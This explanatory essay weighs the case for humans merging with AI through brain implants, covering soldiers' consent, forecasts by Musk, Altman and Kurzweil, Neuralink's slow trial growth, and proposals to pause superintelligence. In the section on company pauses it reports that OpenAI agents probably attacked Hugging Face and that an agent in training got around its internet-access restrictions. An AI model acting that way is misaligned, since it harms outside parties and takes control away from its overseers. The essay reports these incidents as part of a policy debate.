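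### Soldiers' consent

A soldier who doesn't want an implant can't simply resign, as a civilian could. Emanuel and colleagues ask whether the military could ever force someone to accept an enhancement. They also doubt that a volunteer can give informed consent to a device whose long-term effects nobody knows. RAND's researchers suggest an arbitration system outside the chain of command, so that a soldier could object without persuading the officer who wanted her to have the implant.

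Leaving the service with a neural implant could also be difficult. In 2019 researchers didn't know whether removing an implant would return the brain to its earlier state. The military might want to switch off a veteran's ability to control weapons, but her brain could have adapted to the device by then, and Emanuel and colleagues worry that switching it off could leave her with depression or a sense of loss. If the implant stayed in, someone would have to maintain it. RAND reported in 2020 that most implanted sensors lasted only two to five years. At that rate, a soldier would need between four and ten over a 20-year career. The government would also owe her care for any lasting harm.

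Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. Binnendijk and colleagues ask whether refusing would be harder if the order came from a brain implant. A soldier would have to recognise it as an order and not as her own idea, and then have time to refuse before the weapon acted on it.

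## Whether merging is inevitable or a defence that must be chosen

Some advocates of merging think people will eventually merge with AI whether or not they want to. Others think people have to bring the merger about, and may fail. Advocates often make both claims, although the two lead to very different advice.

### A forecast and a call to action

Suppose a town will flood unless its council builds a levee. If the council is certain to build it in time, nobody needs to campaign for it. Otherwise, the danger gives people an excellent reason to campaign, but it doesn't guarantee that the levee will be built. The council might run out of money, or the flood might come first.

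Kurzweil predicts that merging will happen in the 2030s. He gave that decade when Fortune (2013) asked when the average person's brain would be connected to computers, and again in his 2024 book. Altman also predicted in a 2017 essay that the merge "probably cannot be stopped". Musk talked that year about a choice between merging and being left behind, which means people could fail to merge.

Phoenix says both that merging is inevitable and that people should choose it. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes him as saying of holding out against the chip, "Eventually, you won't." Yet his talk is titled *Why humans should merge with AI*, and there is little point in telling people they should do something they are certain to do anyway.

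The claims that merging is inevitable and that it is a defence people must choose can be consistent, if the merge is coming but people can still affect how it goes. Altman seems to have something like this in mind when he writes that humans will either fade out or work out what a successful merge looks like.

However, this only works if the merger that is coming is the kind that would protect people. Everyday reliance on software has already spread to most of the world and will probably continue. Musk's defence requires an AI that users experience as part of themselves, which nobody has yet built. The spread of chatbots is very weak evidence that anyone will build it.

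### How Altman's wording changed

TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* quotes Altman's long June 2025 post on the future of AI, in which he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". The article remarks on the air of inevitability in his predictions.

By then, though, he no longer presented merging as the way for humans to avoid a conflict with a rival species, as he had in 2017. In the 2025 post he wants developers first to solve the alignment problem, which he describes as getting AI to act on what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He lists brain-computer interfaces among the good things that might follow, perhaps a year after a breakthrough in materials science.

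This reverses the order Musk wanted. He told Urban that people shouldn't develop superintelligence "too far" before they could merge with it, whereas Altman expects very capable AI to speed up the invention of the interface. On Altman's schedule, people would live alongside such an AI, unmerged, for as long as it took to design, test and implant the devices. If they could trust it to help design something for billions of brains, they would already have solved most of the problem that merging was supposed to solve, though they might still want the implant.

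On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres thinks he was trying to calm people frightened by layoffs, and contrasts the remark with his 2017 essay. That may well have been his motive, but he was also describing a choice OpenAI could make. If companies can choose to build tools instead of replacements, then it is partly up to them whether the contest between two species that made merging look necessary in 2017 happens at all. One post is weak evidence, though, especially as OpenAI had invested in Merge Labs less than four months earlier.

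### Whether superhuman AI can be stopped

Both the forecast and the call to action assume that superhuman AI is coming. Altman argued in 2017 that it is, because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them.

Even a technology that arrives eventually can be delayed for a long time. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Cloning people would bring little money or power, so it is an easy technology to hold back. Nuclear weapons are a harder case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Treaties, inspections and pressure from allies limited the spread of weapons that governments badly wanted, though they didn't eliminate them.

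Superintelligence is more like nuclear weapons than cloning, because the rewards for building it could be enormous. The podcast Clearer Thinking discusses nuclear weapons and several other precedents, and whether resignation to superintelligence is part of the danger. It probably is, because a company that thinks its rivals are bound to build superintelligence has a reason to build it first. Musk gave Cursor's employees that conclusion in August.

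The most prominent attempt to stop the development of superintelligence is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The statement calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October and named the Trump ally Steve Bannon among the signatories. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, no earlier open letter on AI safety had drawn such a broad group, which included five Nobel laureates. The number of signatures later passed 71,000.

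The signatories want a ban that would end once their stated conditions are met. They show that opposition to building superintelligence extends well beyond a few researchers, which matters because Musk had given up on warnings by 2017. But signatures can't enforce a ban, and none of the governments that host the leading AI companies has adopted this one.

### Pauses at the AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI training in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for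 several weeks.

OpenAI paused work on its models again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a new model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

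Some people also called for a more general slowdown. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV (September 2026). A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), in which he asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that month that Altman agreed with him and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat (September 2026).

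These events make it hard to argue that nobody can stop any part of AI development, since a company can halt a training run within days if its managers are worried enough. But OpenAI began releasing a powerful new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after it restarted its largest run, and Anthropic launched a new Claude ten days after Amodei's essay. Both companies were trying to make their own systems safer, but neither gave up on building more capable ones. Anthropic had also weakened an earlier promise to pause if it lacked safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would now pause for that reason only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

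A lasting stop would require governments to act, and the American government has refused. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (CBS News, September 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". That week he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. The United States and China have agreed to talk about superintelligence, which they would have to do before agreeing on a joint limit, but they are still far from such an agreement.

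Slowing AI for weeks or months has proved possible, but stopping it for years is untested and looks unlikely under present policy. The assumption that superhuman AI is coming therefore remains fairly strong. The further assumption that people have no influence over when it comes is weaker, and the timing matters a great deal to anyone relying on an implant.

### Whether implants will arrive in time

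Musk never said how far would be "too far" for superintelligence to advance before people can merge with it, but he did estimate when the interface would be widely usable. In April 2017, he thought people without disabilities would be able to use one in about eight to ten years, or by about April 2027, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for disabled patients.

Neuralink has not announced an implant in a healthy person. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision impairment, and none for healthy volunteers. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported that the company hopes to put its device in a healthy person by 2030. Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, told an audience in Seoul in 2025 that he expected this in "about three to four years", as quoted in IBTimes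 UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Even if the company succeeds, the first healthy user will probably receive an implant a year or more after Musk's window closes, and an implant in one volunteer is still far from a product that healthy people can use.

The number of patients is growing, though far more slowly than Musk predicted:

| Date | People with a Neuralink implant or enrolled in its trials |
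|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 |
| September 2025 | 12 |
| January 2026 | 21 |
| November 2026 | more than 30 |

The June figure comes from Neurotech Reports (2025), which adds that an older company, Blackrock Neurotech, had many more users at the time. The next two figures come from Clubic's French news article *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, which reports that Musk said in July 2024 that about a thousand people would have the implant by 2026. The latest figure is Neuralink's own, reported by Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

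Silverman reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, the stage where a company gathers the main evidence it needs to sell a device. Neuralink calls it the first such trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. The trial is a step forward, but people with ALS are the only group the announcement mentions, and the company hasn't said how many will take part or when the trial will end. A good result wouldn't automatically allow Neuralink to sell the implant.

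MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* (2017) predicted much of this. It called the timeline "pure malarkey" and compared Neuralink with NeuroPace, which began work in 1997 on an implant to control epileptic seizures and won approval in 2013. If Neuralink also took 16 years, it would win approval in 2032, and only for use in patients. The article identified only one healthy person who had received a brain implant, a scientist who had the operation in Central America to experiment on himself and suffered life-threatening complications.

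Progress for patients has still been impressive. The article gave eight words a minute as the record for typing by brain implant in 2017. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's announcements, some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Several have also matched the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse. This is a great benefit to someone who can't move their hands, but a healthy person would be having brain surgery to get roughly the speed they already have with a mouse.

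She would also want to know the risks. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back within weeks of his operation, and engineers had to change the software to restore his control of the cursor. Neuralink said in January 2026 that it had recorded no serious harm caused by the device. But with only 21 participants, a run of good luck could hide a considerable risk. If the true chance of serious harm were 13 per cent, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none among 21 people:

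0.87<sup>21</sup> ≈ 0.05

Neuralink would need to implant about 3,000 people without a single serious harm to rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence. Even that risk might be too high for surgery on healthy people, since it would mean a million serious injuries for every billion people who merged.

Musk's plan needs billions of users. If the number of users started at 30 and doubled every year, which is probably faster than Neuralink has grown since January, it would reach a billion after 25 years, in late 2051. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely in under 20 years. By the end of 2045, 20 years after that interview, the same growth rate would give about 16 million users, or fewer than one person in 500.

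Sales could grow much faster once a device was approved, as smartphone sales did. Musk promised on the last day of 2025 that large-scale production and almost fully automated surgery would arrive within a year. But phones didn't require surgery, and a healthy person has less to gain from an implant than Neuralink's patients do. Naam told Urban in 2017 that people might not begin getting brain interfaces for reasons other than disability for 50 years, though he hoped he was wrong. The first such users now seem likely to come sooner than that, but everyone else may still take that long.

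The timing condition could still hold if superintelligence took much longer than Ball expects, or if a device outside the skull were enough. On present evidence, an implant seems unlikely to reach most people before it is needed. Short pauses hardly change this, because Neuralink has been adding roughly one participant a month this year, and a two-week pause would usually end before the next participant joined.

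### What it would cost to stop AI

Ball, whom Persuasion describes as the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gives the most thoughtful argument for accepting merging as the least bad option. In his 2024 essay *Humanity's Next Leap*, he imagines everyone having a personal AI assistant, then the equivalent of a company of ten AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand. People would direct these systems without understanding the details of their work, and he wonders how they could stay in control.

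Ball considers three ways governments could stop the growth before it gets that far, and thinks each would require "an unprecedented degree of government surveillance and coercion". Because software costs nothing to copy, a hard limit would commit governments to using violence anywhere in the world to stop people from distributing it. The other two options are putting every AI data centre under a global authority and destroying the data centres. He therefore considers augmentation probably the only way people can keep up.

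Ball is right that a permanent ban could become very intrusive, but it wouldn't have to start that way. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a data centre is much easier to find than a file. Clearer Thinking mentions chip tracking, inspections and limits on training among the ways to buy time. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. Inspectors would be looking for a warehouse at first, but for about 400 chips after five years. After nine years they would be looking for five chips, which somebody could keep in a garage.

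Ball's argument is therefore much stronger against an indefinite ban than against a pause of a few years. The ban's supporters could add that if governments also restricted research into better training methods, the number of chips needed for training would fall more slowly. But governments would then have to police what scientists study and publish, which is the sort of coercion Ball objects to.

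Ball argued against the proposed ban in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate hosted by Shapira. Tegmark is an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. One subject was the danger of one country banning superintelligence while others do not, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. That danger is a serious problem for any ban, but not for the quieter forms of slowing down that companies tried in 2026.

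Ball admits that merging has political problems of its own. He wants people to be free to opt out, but doubts that the market would let them and expects that governments would have to step in. He also hopes that headphones or goggles could replace implants, and suggests that people might need only a better way of using ordinary computers. His idea of "merging" therefore includes much milder options than Musk's, and he acknowledges that nobody knows whether any of them would let people keep pace with AI.

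### Brain surgery as a way to survive

Russell objected to Musk's plan in *Human Compatible* (2019). He remarked that if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, perhaps they have made a mistake somewhere.

Russell's remark doesn't refute the plan on its own. Even if building superintelligence were a mistake, people could still need to merge with it once it existed. But the remark has force because nobody has built superintelligence yet. If the mistake is still avoidable, people should compare what it would take to avoid it with what it would take to operate on billions of brains.

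Musk would probably say that he tried to prevent the mistake and failed. He told Urban that merging was "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction.

Russell's deferential AI is one of several alternatives to merging, and it would protect people with or without implants. Nobody yet knows how to build it reliably, but Musk's AI layer would also need to be loyal to its user, so merging doesn't avoid the difficulty.

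Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, wants countries to halt AI development. He has suggested using the time to make people more intelligent by biological means, so they could work out how to build AI safely. They would need to understand the problem before anyone built a superintelligence, but wouldn't have to keep up with one.

Musk rejected genetics as too slow, and the gains might also be small. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of about ten embryos would add roughly 2.5 IQ points on average, with the genetic data then available. An enhancement that worked on adults would be much quicker, but nobody has demonstrated one. Without a long pause in AI development, biological enhancement looks even less likely than implants to be ready in time. Still, Musk's preferred route has also been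 slow, as Neuralink now hopes for its first healthy user 13 years after his interview.

The best case for "directionally correct" is that people can pursue all of these at once. Money spent on electrodes doesn't prevent anyone from studying deferential AI, and the electrodes help paralysed people whatever happens. But the promise of merging could do harm if it made people less willing to slow AI down. Suppose a pause would raise the chance that humans stay in control by 30 percentage points, and merging would raise it by 5. If faith in merging cut the chance of a pause from 50 to 30 per cent, it would lower the chance of staying in control by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, more than merging would add. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the effect, but the possibility is a good reason not to present merging as inevitable.

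A pause could also give engineers time to find out whether implants are safe and useful for healthy people. Someone who really believes the interface has to come before superintelligence should therefore want, more than most people do, to slow AI down. Musk's remark that "Dario is right" is consistent with that belief, but his plan to build uncontrollable AI before his rivals do is not.
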